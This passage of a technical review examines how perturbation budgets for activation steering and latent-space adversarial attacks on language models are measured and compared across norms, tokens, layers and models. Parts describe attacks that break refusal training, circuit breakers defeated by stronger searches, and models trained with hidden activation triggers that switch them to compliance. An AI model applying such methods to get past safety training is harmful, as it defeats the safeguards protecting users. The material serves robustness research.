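The number of examples that would have the same effect as a given push depends on how many are already in the prompt. If k = ½ and γ = 1, a push that adds 2 to the log-odds has the same effect as 4 examples when the prompt has none, since √4 = 2. When the prompt already has 16, the same push has the effect of adding 20 more, since √36 − √16 = 2. The formula also fails for pushes stronger than 1.5 or 3, depending on the persona.

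### Whether the definition settles the answer

A conversion like this can't serve as a budget for testing the same behaviour. Suppose researchers allow each model any push worth up to ten examples of harmful compliance. A model that is more resistant to pushes gets a longer one, until its compliance has moved as far as ten examples would move it. The test then measures how the model responds to examples, and doesn't show whether it is especially resistant to perturbations. If the budget were "a push that raises compliance by 20 points", every model's compliance would rise by exactly 20 points. Li and colleagues' method has the same problem, because a classifier has only one output, which would have to both set the budget and be the behaviour tested. Their method and that of Bigelow and colleagues are useful for translating between kinds of influence, which is a different task from measuring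 robustness.

Limits on off-target effects avoid this circularity. Luo and colleagues set their coefficients on neutral prompts, and Raj caps losses on exams unrelated to flattery or refusal. Neither rule fixes in advance how much the tested behaviour will change.

A budget stated by its effects makes the result depend on how fragile the rest of the model is. Suppose refusal gives way at a push of 20% of the norm in both a chat model and a safety-trained copy, but the original loses 3 points on the protected exams at 25% and the copy loses them at 15%. Under a 3-point budget, the original fails the refusal test and the copy passes, even though its refusals are no firmer. This result may suit someone asking whether an attacker could get a capable model that no longer refuses, since the copy is harder to misuse in that way, but it misleads someone asking how large a push the model's refusals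 can withstand.

The budget also depends on which benchmarks are used. In Raj's study, MMLU often limited the size of the perturbation in Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often did so in the other three models. Dropping one benchmark would therefore loosen the budget for some models more than for others.

The method that wins a comparison can depend on which effects are counted. On Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer method of Heyman and Vandeputte beat prompting by 1.12 to 1.08 on a 0–2 score that combines expression of the concept, fluency and relevance. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including this one, and also counted losses in knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Under their default way of combining the measures, no activation method expressed a concept more strongly than prompting without also having greater side effects overall.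 Steering usually kept its intended effect when the prompts were not in English, but fluency and relevance suffered more. The same perturbation can therefore stay within a budget for side effects in English but exceed it in another language, such as Korean.

Worst-case searches raise a more serious difficulty. A steering vector is applied to every prompt, so its off-target effect is easy to define. PGD fits a separate δ to each harmful prompt, and that δ is never applied to a neutral prompt unless the experimenter does so as a check. Even then, the search could look for a perturbation that has little effect on the neutral prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter models of Wang and colleagues, fewer than about 8 of 4,096 directions accounted for most of the output's sensitivity in a typical context. By that rough count, 48 neutral prompts constrain at most about 400 directions and leave thousands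 nearly unconstrained.

With no limit on length, the search could use those directions to overwrite what the model had computed about the harmful prompt, with almost no measured effect. A worst-case test with an effect-based budget therefore also needs a length limit.

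## Which norm, how many positions and how hard the search

A length limit such as "ε = 1" leaves out most of what an attacker is allowed to do. The reader also needs to know which norm it uses, how many tokens the perturbation covers, how often the experimenter applies it and how thoroughly they searched for it. This is true whether ε is measured in raw units, fractions of the activation norm or standard deviations.

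### Converting between L∞ and L2

The longest perturbations an L∞ budget of ε permits are at the corners of a cube, where every entry is +ε or −ε. As in the earlier BERT example, their L2 length is ε√d, which is 64ε when d = 4,096.

That gives the greatest length, but it does not turn an L∞ test into an equivalent L2 test. Suppose the behaviour depends on a score w·h, where w is a list of weights. An L∞ budget of ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An L2 budget of r can change it by at most r‖w‖₂. The two budgets are equally damaging when

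$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}$$

If the score depends on a single entry, r equals ε. If it depends equally on all 4,096 entries, r is 64ε. If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution, r is about 51ε. In the three-entry example near the start, the ratio r/ε is 2.5/1.5, which is why the refusal broke at 0.4 under L∞ and 0.67 under L2. An experimenter who doesn't know w can't convert one result into the other.

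The choice of norm can reverse a trend. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes that image classifiers become easier to fool as resolution rises. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell from 0.000667 for images of size 64 to 0.0000432 for images of size 400, a 15-fold drop. If those sizes are the sides of square images, the larger ones have 39 times as many pixels, so the total L2 length of the change rose by about 60%, which makes larger images harder to fool by that measure.

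Research on language models uses both L2 and L∞ limits. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) notes that latent adversarial training usually limits the L2 norm. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) uses an L∞ limit to compare layers, with ε set at 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the largest coordinate anywhere in the prompt's activations. Because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per activation, a limit of 0.1% allows the perturbation at each token to have an L2 norm of up to 4.8% of that coordinate. If an ordinary token's norm is a tenth of the largest coordinate, the perturbation can be 48% as long as the token's activation.

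### Random controls from the same ball

An L∞ budget also makes it easy to choose a control that is too weak. If an experimenter draws each entry uniformly between −ε and ε, its square averages ε²/3. The length of the whole vector is therefore close to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{4096/3} \approx 37\varepsilon$$

Nearly every draw is between 36ε and 38ε long. An attack that uses the corners is 64ε long, 1.73 times as long as its control.

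An L2 ball doesn't have this problem. In 4,096 dimensions, half of its volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of the radius, so a uniform draw is almost always nearly as long as the budget allows.

Jiang and colleagues used both kinds of control. They trained models to refuse as usual but to comply when a small, fixed vector is added at one middle layer. In the L∞ comparison across layers, the control was a uniform draw from the same ball. Median attack success on Gemma was 79% for the search and 0% for the control, while on Qwen it was 25% and 17%. A difference in length between the searched and random perturbations is unlikely to explain the gap on Gemma, but it could explain part of the gap on Qwen. They also ran an L2 attack on the same Qwen model, at the layer with the trained weakness, using a control of matched length. The attack succeeded on 82% of prompts and the control on 7%, so direction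 clearly matters in Qwen, at least at that layer.

A simple way to make the random baseline comparable in an L∞ test is to record the L2 length of each perturbation the search finds and rescale a random perturbation to that length. Drawing random corners of the L∞ box matches the lengths only if the search also ends at corners.

### One token or the whole prompt

A budget can limit the perturbation of each token separately or of all the tokens together. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which trains GPT-2 Small against perturbed embeddings, gives every ordinary token its own L2 ball, with a radius proportional to the mean embedding norm. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) sets one limit for the whole sequence of embeddings.

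With an L2 limit of r per token, perturbations on k tokens can reach a combined length of r√k, which is 10r for 100 tokens. With a limit of r on the whole prompt, the combined length can't exceed r, whether the search perturbs a single token by r or each of the 100 tokens by r/10. Lengthening the prompt from 25 tokens to 400 quadruples the maximum combined length under the per-token limit. Under the whole-prompt limit the maximum stays at r, so an even split gives each token a quarter as much as before.

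Under L∞, capping each token and capping the whole prompt are the same rule, because both limit every entry of every token. The combined L2 length still grows with the number of tokens, and can reach 640ε for 100 tokens with 4,096 entries each. Jiang and colleagues score their attacks by dividing the loss of safety by the logarithm of this combined length (plus one), so the denominator grows with the length of the prompt.

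The search may also use one vector at every token or fit a separate vector to each. With 100 tokens and 4,096 entries per vector, a shared vector has 4,096 free values, while separate vectors have 409,600 in total. Both searches can have the same limit per token and the same maximum combined length, so neither figure reflects this 100-fold difference.

Perturbing more positions doesn't always make the effect more reliable. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that a single vector, added to several existing tokens, can exactly reproduce the effect of extra prompt text on an attention output. But the vector is fitted to one particular activation, and steering more tokens can narrow the range of other activations for which the match still holds.

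### One push or hundreds

An experimenter can perturb a model only while it processes the prompt, or perturb every new token as well. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains that repeated perturbation can make steering unstable because each perturbation also affects later tokens, which are then perturbed themselves. The paper instead proposes a single change to the information that attention has stored about the prompt, made before the model starts generating text.

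*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measures how much the choice of tokens matters. For each choice, it gives the smallest steering factor at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent:

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
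| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The factor that breaks the model differs by about 17 times in Gemma and 27 times in Llama, depending only on where the push is applied. Steering up to 32 generated tokens had the same threshold as steering one prompt token, so the number of pushes doesn't predict the result, and multiplying a coefficient by that number would not put these four settings on a common scale. One possible reason is that both of these settings leave most of the prompt intact, whereas pushing every prompt token damages the question the model is answering.

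A perturbation that is large at each position can still be small in total if it is applied at few positions. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models, and on its 1.7-billion-parameter model it adds a vector with the same norm as the activation, but only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, starting at the 256th generated token. If paragraphs average 50 tokens, it perturbs about 2% of the tokens after that point. Its random controls have the same norm and schedule, so the comparison is fair. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues tested honesty by adding a small amount of noise at every step of generation.

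### Counting dimensions instead of length

The difference between a shared vector and separate ones suggests another way to measure an attack, by the number of activation entries it controls. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested this on small models. Fort perturbed the embeddings of the first a tokens of a random text, with no limit on length. A search of 300 steps then tried to make the model produce an exact string of random tokens. The longest string that the search could force about half the time followed

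$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n}$$

Here f is the fraction of entries controlled at each token, and n is the number of texts on which one perturbation has to work, each with its own target string. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled activation can determine. For Pythia-1.4B, with 2,048 entries per activation, κ was about 128. Controlling two activations doubled the length of the string, and controlling half the entries halved it, as the formula predicts.

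Fort's explanation is that the attacker needs enough bits of input to specify the output. An activation with d entries of p bits each carries dp bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits per controlled output bit is therefore

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa\,\log_2 V}$$

For Pythia-1.4B, this ratio is (2,048 × 16)/(128 × 15.6), or about 16. It ranged from 15 to 25 across five Pythia models and from 27 to 49 in three others. Phi-1's activations have as many entries as Pythia-1.4B's, but a single Phi-1 activation determines only 43 tokens.

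A later experiment supports the linear law but not a common slope. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed vectors in front of a text and optimised them until the model reproduced it. With one vector, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139 tokens of random words, close to Fort's 128 despite a different method and a stricter standard of success. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, although Llama-3.2-1B fell below the line. It reproduced 512 tokens of book text with one vector and 7,168 with 16, or 448 per vector.

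Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 316 tokens of random words from one vector, more than twice as many as Pythia-1.4B, although vectors in both models have 2,048 entries. Kuratov and colleagues found that newer models generally use more of a vector's theoretical capacity, and suggest that better pre-training is part of the reason. So controlling 2,048 entries gives different amounts of control in different models, just as a perturbation with a raw length of 1 disturbs different models by different amounts.

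A perturbation's length doesn't fully describe the budget, because the number of entries changed also matters. By Fort's law, separate vectors at 100 positions can control about 100 times as much text as one vector at one position. But Fort left perturbations of limited size to future work, so we can't tell from the law how much control remains when ε is small.

A limit on the number of entries is not enough by itself either. An attacker may need to dictate only the first few words of a compliant answer. If the law held for very small fractions of an activation, forcing four tokens in Pythia-1.4B would take 4/128 of one activation, or 64 entries. This is an extrapolation, since the smallest fraction Fort tested was an eighth.

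Easley and Farquhar (2026) provide some evidence in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that controlling a small fraction of the embedding dimensions is enough for an attack to succeed. They varied the attack's strength by changing the share of dimensions it controlled, from 1/32 to all of them. With full control, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against Gemma 2 9B with their strongest defence, and 95% of the time against the standard instruction-tuned model. Models with the older defences they compared were less robust to an attack on 1/32 of the dimensions than their own model was to an attack on all of them.

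### Search effort

When a search finds no damaging perturbation, a better search may still find one within the same budget, and the difference in success rate can be large. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) re-examined two models trained to disrupt their own internal processing of harmful content. The original evaluation had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for attacks on the embeddings. Changing the optimiser, the starting point and the number of generations raised the success rate to 100% for both models. The models themselves had not changed, so the original rates were low mostly because the first search was weak.

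The number of steps can change the apparent gap between models. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which each example first failed during a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.1. With ordinary training, most examples failed after the first update. With training against attacks at ε = 0.1, failures were scattered throughout the search, and with training at ε = 0.2, examples often did not fail in all 20 steps. A one-step test would therefore have made the classifier trained at ε = 0.1 look much closer to the one trained at ε = 0.2.

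Extra restarts raise the success rate too, because a model counts as having failed if any one attempt succeeds. If each restart independently has a 5% chance of finding a damaging perturbation, at least one of 20 restarts will find one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Comparisons between models can be more stable than the absolute rates. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised attack success on every vision model but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable.

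The objective, which is the quantity the search optimizes, can also affect the success rate. Jiang and colleagues searched for perturbations that made the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", then used a separate classifier to judge the full answer. A model could begin that way and still refuse, or give a harmful answer that begins differently, so a low success rate might mean that the search used the wrong objective.

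A report should give the number and size of the steps, the number of restarts and the objective, and show that more search doesn't change the result. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models, helps by scoring the attack at every step instead of only at the end. If success is still rising at the last step, the search stopped too early. If it has levelled off, the experimenter can double the steps, add restarts and check whether the result changes.

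A plateau can still be misleading, because a badly designed search may get stuck the same way every time. Trying a second optimiser or objective helps rule this out. So does removing the length limit, because a search that can replace the activation entirely should be able to break almost any model. If it still fails, its failures at small budgets are no evidence of robustness.

### Two tests that both report "ε = 1"

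Suppose two laboratories test models with 4,096 entries per activation on 100-token prompts, and each reports that its model still refused at ε = 1. The first used an L2 limit on the whole prompt, and the second used an L∞ limit and fitted a separate vector to every prompt token. The table shows how long a perturbation can be under these two budgets and under some others that a report could also describe as ε = 1.

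| What "ε = 1" limits | Greatest L2 length at one token | Greatest combined L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| L2, whole prompt (first laboratory) | 1 | 1 |
| L2, each prompt token | 1 | 10 |
| L∞, last prompt token only | 64 | 64 |
| L∞, each prompt token (second laboratory) | 64 | 640 |
| L∞, each prompt token and 300 generated tokens | 64 | 1,280 |

The second laboratory allowed 640 times the combined length, with a factor of 64 from the norm and 10 from the number of tokens. If every activation has a norm of 100, its attack could turn each one by up to 40 degrees. The first laboratory's attack could turn a single activation by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if it left the other 99 unchanged.

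The step size can widen the gap further. If the first laboratory's search started from zero and took ten steps of length 0.01, it tried no perturbation longer than 0.1. If the second laboratory's search reached the corners of its cube, it tried perturbations up to 6,400 times as long.

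## Does an equal budget press equally hard at every layer?

Perturbations of the same relative size can have very different effects at different layers. A perturbation passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, and some layers enlarge it while others shrink it. Using a relative budget to compare layers therefore relies on an assumption that may not hold, that a perturbation of 10% of the activation norm is as strong at layer 5 as at layer 25.

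### Gain times norm

For small pushes, calculus gives a simple expression for the effect. Let F be the part of the model after layer ℓ, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how the output responds to a small change in each entry of the activation h. Then

$$F(h+\delta) - F(h) \approx J\,\delta$$

If the push has length s and direction d, the output changes by about s × g, where g = ‖J d‖ is the model's local gain at that layer in that direction. A relative budget sets s = c‖h‖, so the change is about

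$$c \times g \times \|h\|$$

Perturbations therefore have equal effects at two layers only if gain times norm is the same at both, when they are set as equal fractions of the activation norm, or only if the gain is the same, when they are set to equal raw lengths. Here is an invented example.

| Layer | Activation norm | Gain | Effect of a push of length 5 | Effect of a push of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
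| Early | 50 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Late, if gain falls as the norm grows | 200 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Late, if gain stays the same | 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

Real models probably mix the last two cases, because a push reaches the output by two routes, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* separates. In the first, the residual stream carries the push itself to the final normalisation, which divides it by the final norm. That norm is roughly the same wherever a small push started, so a push of length 5 has roughly the same effect by this route from any layer. The second route runs through the later blocks, which normalise their input, so the next block's response depends on the size of the push as a fraction of the norm. A raw budget equalises the first effect across layers and a relative budget comes closer to equalising the second, but no single unit does both.

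### What happens to early and late pushes

A push near the end of the model can affect only the few layers that remain. After the last layer, it can change the scores of possible next tokens but not how the model processes the question. A push there on any prompt token except the final one has no effect on the answer, because no attention blocks remain to carry it to other tokens. A budget that covers 100 prompt tokens therefore allows much less influence on the answer at the last layers than at the first.

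An early push passes through many layers. *AG-REPA* (2026), a study of models that generate audio, writes the combined effect of the layers as a product:

$$J_{1\to L} = \left(I + \frac{\partial f_L}{\partial z_{L-1}}\right)\cdots\left(I + \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)$$

In each factor, the identity matrix I represents the copy that the residual stream carries forward, and the derivative represents the layer's response. According to the paper, the product may amplify, preserve or attenuate a push, so an early push does not necessarily have more effect just because it passes through more layers. Small changes at each layer also compound. If every layer shrinks a push by 5%, about a fifth of its length remains after 30 layers, while 5% growth per layer makes it 4.3 times as long.

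The direction of an early perturbation matters too. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes the full Jacobians of three large language models. Early layers mainly rotate perturbations, while late layers mostly stretch or shrink them along fixed axes. Together, the layers funnel perturbations into a small share of the available dimensions. This effect comes from training, not from the architecture. A random early perturbation probably loses most of its length as it passes through later layers, whereas an attack can be optimized to use the directions that survive. If so, the gap between a worst-case attack and its random control will vary with depth.

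### Measurements of growth and gain

Some of the best evidence for relative budgets comes from tests confined to a single layer's activations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of OLMo-2 1B, then added noise to the activations until the classifiers failed. The typical size of an activation entry grew about eightfold with depth. In raw units, the late layers appeared 7 to 15 times as robust as the early ones. Scaling the noise to each layer's activations removed most of this difference, and the ratio stayed near 2. But the test leaves out the layers that come after the one being tested, so it can't show that equal relative budgets have equal effects on the model's answers.

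Activations in GPT-2 also spread over a similar range of directions at every depth. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) scaled each token's activation to length 1, then averaged over the tokens in each of 20 prompts. The average vector had a length between 0.76 and 0.87 at all twelve blocks. This implies a typical angle of roughly 40 to 55 degrees between two tokens' activations, so a 10-degree turn is a similar fraction of that angle at every block.

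*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) tracked small errors through six models and measured ρ, the relative error leaving a layer divided by the relative error entering it. A perturbation of relative size c reaches the last layer with relative size c multiplied by the ρ of every later layer. Perturbations of equal relative size would arrive equally large from every layer only if ρ were 1 throughout.

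| Model | Layer transitions that shrink the relative error | Largest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

In GPT-2 Small, an error that enters at the first layer reaches the last at no more than 64% (0.96¹¹) of its original relative size, so a perturbation of the same relative size has less effect on the last layer when it is applied early. In Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, about half of the layer-to-layer transitions shrink the error and half enlarge it. These changes may largely cancel, in which case equal relative budgets would have more similar effects across layers in those models. GPT-2 Medium's last layer doubles the error from every earlier layer, so the doubling doesn't change how those layers compare.

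These ratios describe small errors, and large ones can behave differently. Basu and colleagues compressed the weights of GPT-2 Small one layer at a time. Compressing the first layer raised perplexity from 23 to over 1.5 million, while compressing any one of layers 6 to 10 raised it only to between 26 and 29. The values of ρ can't explain this, because they imply that errors from the first layer shrink the most. Compression must have introduced larger errors there, or errors in more damaging directions.

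Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, measured gain more directly in GPT-2-large on ten tasks, including toxicity, irony and sentiment. At each of the model's 36 layers, they estimated a direction for the concept, pushed the last token's activation by 0.1 each way along it, and recorded the change in a concept score at the end of the model. The gain rose steadily with depth on some tasks. On others it was high across a wide band of middle and late layers, or rose and then fell.

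They also looked for the way to spread a push over several layers that achieves a given effect with the smallest sum of squared lengths. The best schedule pushes each layer in proportion to its gain. Using the same push at every layer often required a sum two to five times as large. If the layers' effects add, this ratio equals the average squared gain divided by the square of the average gain, so the standard deviation of the gain is one to two times its mean. Equal raw pushes therefore have very different effects at different layers.

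Pushing only the last layer often needed about ten times as much budget as the best schedule. If all 36 layers had equal gain, pushing any single layer would need 36 times as much, so the last layer was more sensitive than average. Pushing a single early layer often needed ten to several thousand times as much budget as the best schedule.

A relative budget would widen this gap, because where gain and norm both rise with depth, their product rises faster than either. However, the score measures the final activation along the concept's direction, so a late push along nearly the same direction raises the score almost automatically. The effect on the text the model writes could be smaller.

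### Plateaus and their edges

The local gain describes how the output responds to pushes small enough for the response to be proportional to their size. Around many real activations, small pushes change the output almost not at all, but it shifts abruptly once the push is large enough. Researchers call the region where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. By the earlier formula for angles, a perturbation has to be at least 64% as long as the activation to turn it that far. When the rotation started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics, the output began to change immediately.

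Training seems to create these regions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found no such regions in models with random weights. They also found that the boundaries between regions were sharper after more training and in larger models.

Depth also affects how a model responds to a change in its activations. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token and gradually moved the activation in GPT-2 Large from one text's value to the other's. When they did this at earlier layers, the plateaus were flatter and the boundary between them was sharper. The main factor was the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers also sharpened the boundary more than late ones did. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward networks fixed removed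 the plateaus, while doing the same for attention had little effect. Some pairs of texts showed no plateau.

The ranking of layers can depend on the budget. Suppose a push at an early layer doesn't weaken a refusal until it reaches 20% of the activation norm, at which point the refusal disappears. At a late layer, the refusal weakens steadily as the push grows and disappears at 30%. With a budget of 10%, the late layer looks more fragile because the refusal has already weakened there, but with a budget of 25%, the refusal has disappeared only at the early layer. The gain measured with tiny pushes would predict the first result but not the second.

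A perturbation's effect can depend as much on its direction as on its layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations without changing their norm and recorded the angle at which later activations changed by a set amount. In an early layer, the most sensitive directions had up to about 70 times as much effect on the output probabilities as the least sensitive. One would therefore learn very little about the layers by comparing a sensitive direction at layer 5 with an insensitive one at layer 20.

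They also compared directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. Their typical fit implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts has to be about 5% longer than a push along either one to leave the plateau. The same pattern appeared in six models, but not with random directions. This small difference means that the set of equally disruptive pushes is close to an ellipsoid but not exactly one. Heimersheim had earlier reported a larger contrast: pushes towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than random ones. He later wrote that differences in the baselines might explain much of it.

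### Two experiments across depth

Casper and colleagues tried to make layers comparable by setting the bound to a proportion of the activation norm in each batch. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer text classifier, with latent adversarial training to detect descriptions of people being injured. They tested it on ordinary passages and on passages people had written to fool it. Most early layers gave relatively good results, and layer 3 gave the best, averaged over three training runs. They chose layer 4 of the 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat.

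The sweep shows where training helped most, which is not necessarily where the model was most sensitive. Perturbing layer 3 trains the 21 layers after it to handle the perturbation, while perturbing layer 20 trains only four. Early perturbations may also resemble changes of wording more closely than later ones do. To separate these explanations, one could repeat the sweep with the fraction adjusted at each layer so that the perturbations initially raise the classifier's loss by the same amount. If layer 3 still gave the best result, unequal initial effects on the loss would not be the reason.

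The second experiment concerns steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of directions called features. They selected 100 refusal-related features at each of several layers of Gemma-2-2B and tried the same coefficients, up to 20, on all of them. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Twelve features never reached this threshold at layer 20, and 27 never reached it at layer 22. At layer 24, so many outputs became incoherent that the researchers left the layer out of their main analysis.

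They attribute the collapse to larger activation norms at layer 24 (about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22), which they say made the same coefficients apply about 2.5 times more force. This is puzzling because their formula adds the coefficient times the feature's direction, without multiplying by the activation norm.

If the formula is right, the push had the same length at both layers. For a feature direction of length 1, a coefficient of 20 would be 27% of the activation norm at layer 22 but only 11% at layer 24. If the coefficient was instead multiplied by the norm, the push was 2.5 times longer at layer 24 but the same fraction of the norm at both layers. In either case, the fraction was no larger at layer 24 than at layer 22, yet coherence collapsed only at layer 24. This is evidence against the idea that the same fraction has the same effect at every layer, but it comes from only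 one model, and the features at the two layers were different.

### Choosing which layer to test

The simplest rule is to test one fixed layer. This suits a comparison between two versions of a model, but safety training can change which layer is most vulnerable for a given behaviour. If refusals are easiest to break at layer 16 in the original and at layer 20 in the trained copy, a test at layer 16 will exaggerate the improvement. The experimenter can conclude only that refusals have become harder to break at layer 16.

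Researchers can compare models with different numbers of layers at the same fractional depth, such as halfway through. This is a reasonable starting point, but layers at the same fractional depth may not have the same function. The layers that Raj selected were much deeper in Qwen2.5 than in three other models. In Khan and colleagues' study, 27% of features missed the threshold at 85% of the depth of Gemma-2-2B, and 46% at 86% of the depth of Gemma-2-9B. A difference between models at matched depth may reflect which layers perform which functions more than how robust each model is.

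A full depth profile avoids that choice by testing every layer at several budgets and reporting all the results. With 32 layers, six budgets and 100 prompts, this takes 19,200 searches, so a first pass might test only every fourth layer. If one version of a model resists larger pushes than another at every layer, it is more robust under that test, even if the same fraction means different things at layer 5 and layer 25. If the curves cross, the profile shows where each version is weaker, but not which is more robust overall.

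Reporting the worst layer found best fits the purpose of a worst-case test, since an attacker with access to the activations can choose the layer. Gu and colleagues, for example, did this. But which layer is worst depends on the unit used to measure the budget. A relative budget allows larger perturbations where activation norms are larger, often in later layers, so the worst layer may be later under a relative budget than under a raw one.

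Picking the layer with the highest measured success rate also exaggerates the result. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time at all 32 layers, and the experimenter tests 100 separate prompts at each. The highest measured rate will average about 60% by chance alone. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the success rate on another avoids this bias.

A single-layer result applies only to attacks on one layer. Even the result for the most vulnerable layer can understate the effect of perturbing several layers at once. If 36 layers have equal gain and their effects add, an attacker can replace a perturbation at one layer with perturbations one sixth as long at all 36. The combined L2 length stays the same, but the total effect is six times as large.

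### An experiment to settle the disagreement

The disagreement could be tested on a single model. At every layer, an experimenter would push the activations along a direction for the same concept, along the most damaging direction that a search finds, and along random directions with realistic statistics. The pushes would range from 1% of the activation norm to the size at which the model's text becomes incoherent. For each push, the experimenter would record the loss of refusal on harmful prompts and the KL divergence on neutral ones. They would measure the local gain separately, using very small pushes.

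If a relative budget has the same effect at every layer, the curves for different layers will coincide when plotted against the fraction c. If the local-gain account is right, they will coincide only after c is multiplied by each layer's gain and norm. If there are plateaus, even this correction should fail for larger pushes, especially at early layers. No conversion factor could then make one budget equivalent at every layer, and experimenters would have to report the whole curve.

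## Can a budget be compared across models?

Two separately trained models differ in training data, width and activation scale, and their layers at the same depth may have different functions. A budget that works for two versions of one model may therefore be of little use for comparing unrelated models.

### Raw coefficients in Llama and Gemma

Raw coefficients are the clearest example of a budget that can't be compared across models. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to make two models write with a chosen emotion. They added each feature's direction to the last token's activation about halfway through the model. For the 12 emotions in their main set, Llama 3.1 8B needed coefficients of 8 to 14, while Gemma 2 9B needed 200 to 1,200.

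They attribute most of this 75- to 100-fold gap to how the feature vectors are scaled. Every vector in the Gemma autoencoder has length 1, while the Llama vectors they used have lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. But their formula divides each vector by its length before multiplying by the coefficient, so a coefficient of 8 gives a push of length 8 in either model. Even without that step, the vector lengths would explain only a factor of about two.

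The size of the activations is a better explanation. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured mean activation norms near the middle of four models: 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Dividing Presa and de Oliveira's coefficients by these norms gives only rough relative strengths, because the two studies used different prompts and slightly different layers.

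| Effect of the push | Llama coefficient | Gemma coefficient | Share of norm, Llama | Share of norm, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most emotions | 8 | 800 | 85% | 198% |
| Stronger "I am a language model" voice | 4 | 300 | 43% | 74% |
| Emotion shown through physical detail | 4.5 | 80 | 48% | 20% |
| Text collapses (same feature as second row) | 12 | about 600 | 128% | about 149% |

When strength is measured as a share of each model's activation norm, the hundredfold gap shrinks to a little over twofold for most emotions. The strengths at which the text collapses differ by a factor of 50 in raw units but by less than 20% in relative ones. However, steering takes a larger share of the norm in Gemma for emotions and in Llama for physical detail, so the relative unit doesn't show that either model is easier to steer in general. The coefficients used also worked, but smaller ones might have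 too. Gemma's sadness feature, for example, was effective anywhere from 200 to 1,200.

*Rule vs.Consequence* set pushes to the same share of the activation norm in a Llama and a Qwen model, which took coefficients of 2 and 60, and found the same qualitative effects in both. The paper concludes that a push's size relative to the activation norm matters and its raw size does not. The result is good evidence against using raw coefficients to compare budgets across models, but two pushes can have the same kind of effect without being equally strong.

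Giving all the steering vectors in a layer the same length, as Raj does, makes coefficients comparable between behaviours but not between models.

### A trend with model size that depended on the measurement

A unit that isn't comparable across models can also produce a false finding. Wu and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to steer towards a concept, using 17 models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters.

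To build a direction for a concept such as Paris, the researchers averaged the activations on sentences about Paris and subtracted the average on neutral sentences. They then added the direction while the model processed unrelated prompts. In the simplest version, they kept the direction at its original length, fixed the raw coefficient and the layer, and measured the probability that the next token belonged to the concept. The effect rose steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A researcher could easily have reported from this result that steerability emerges with scale.

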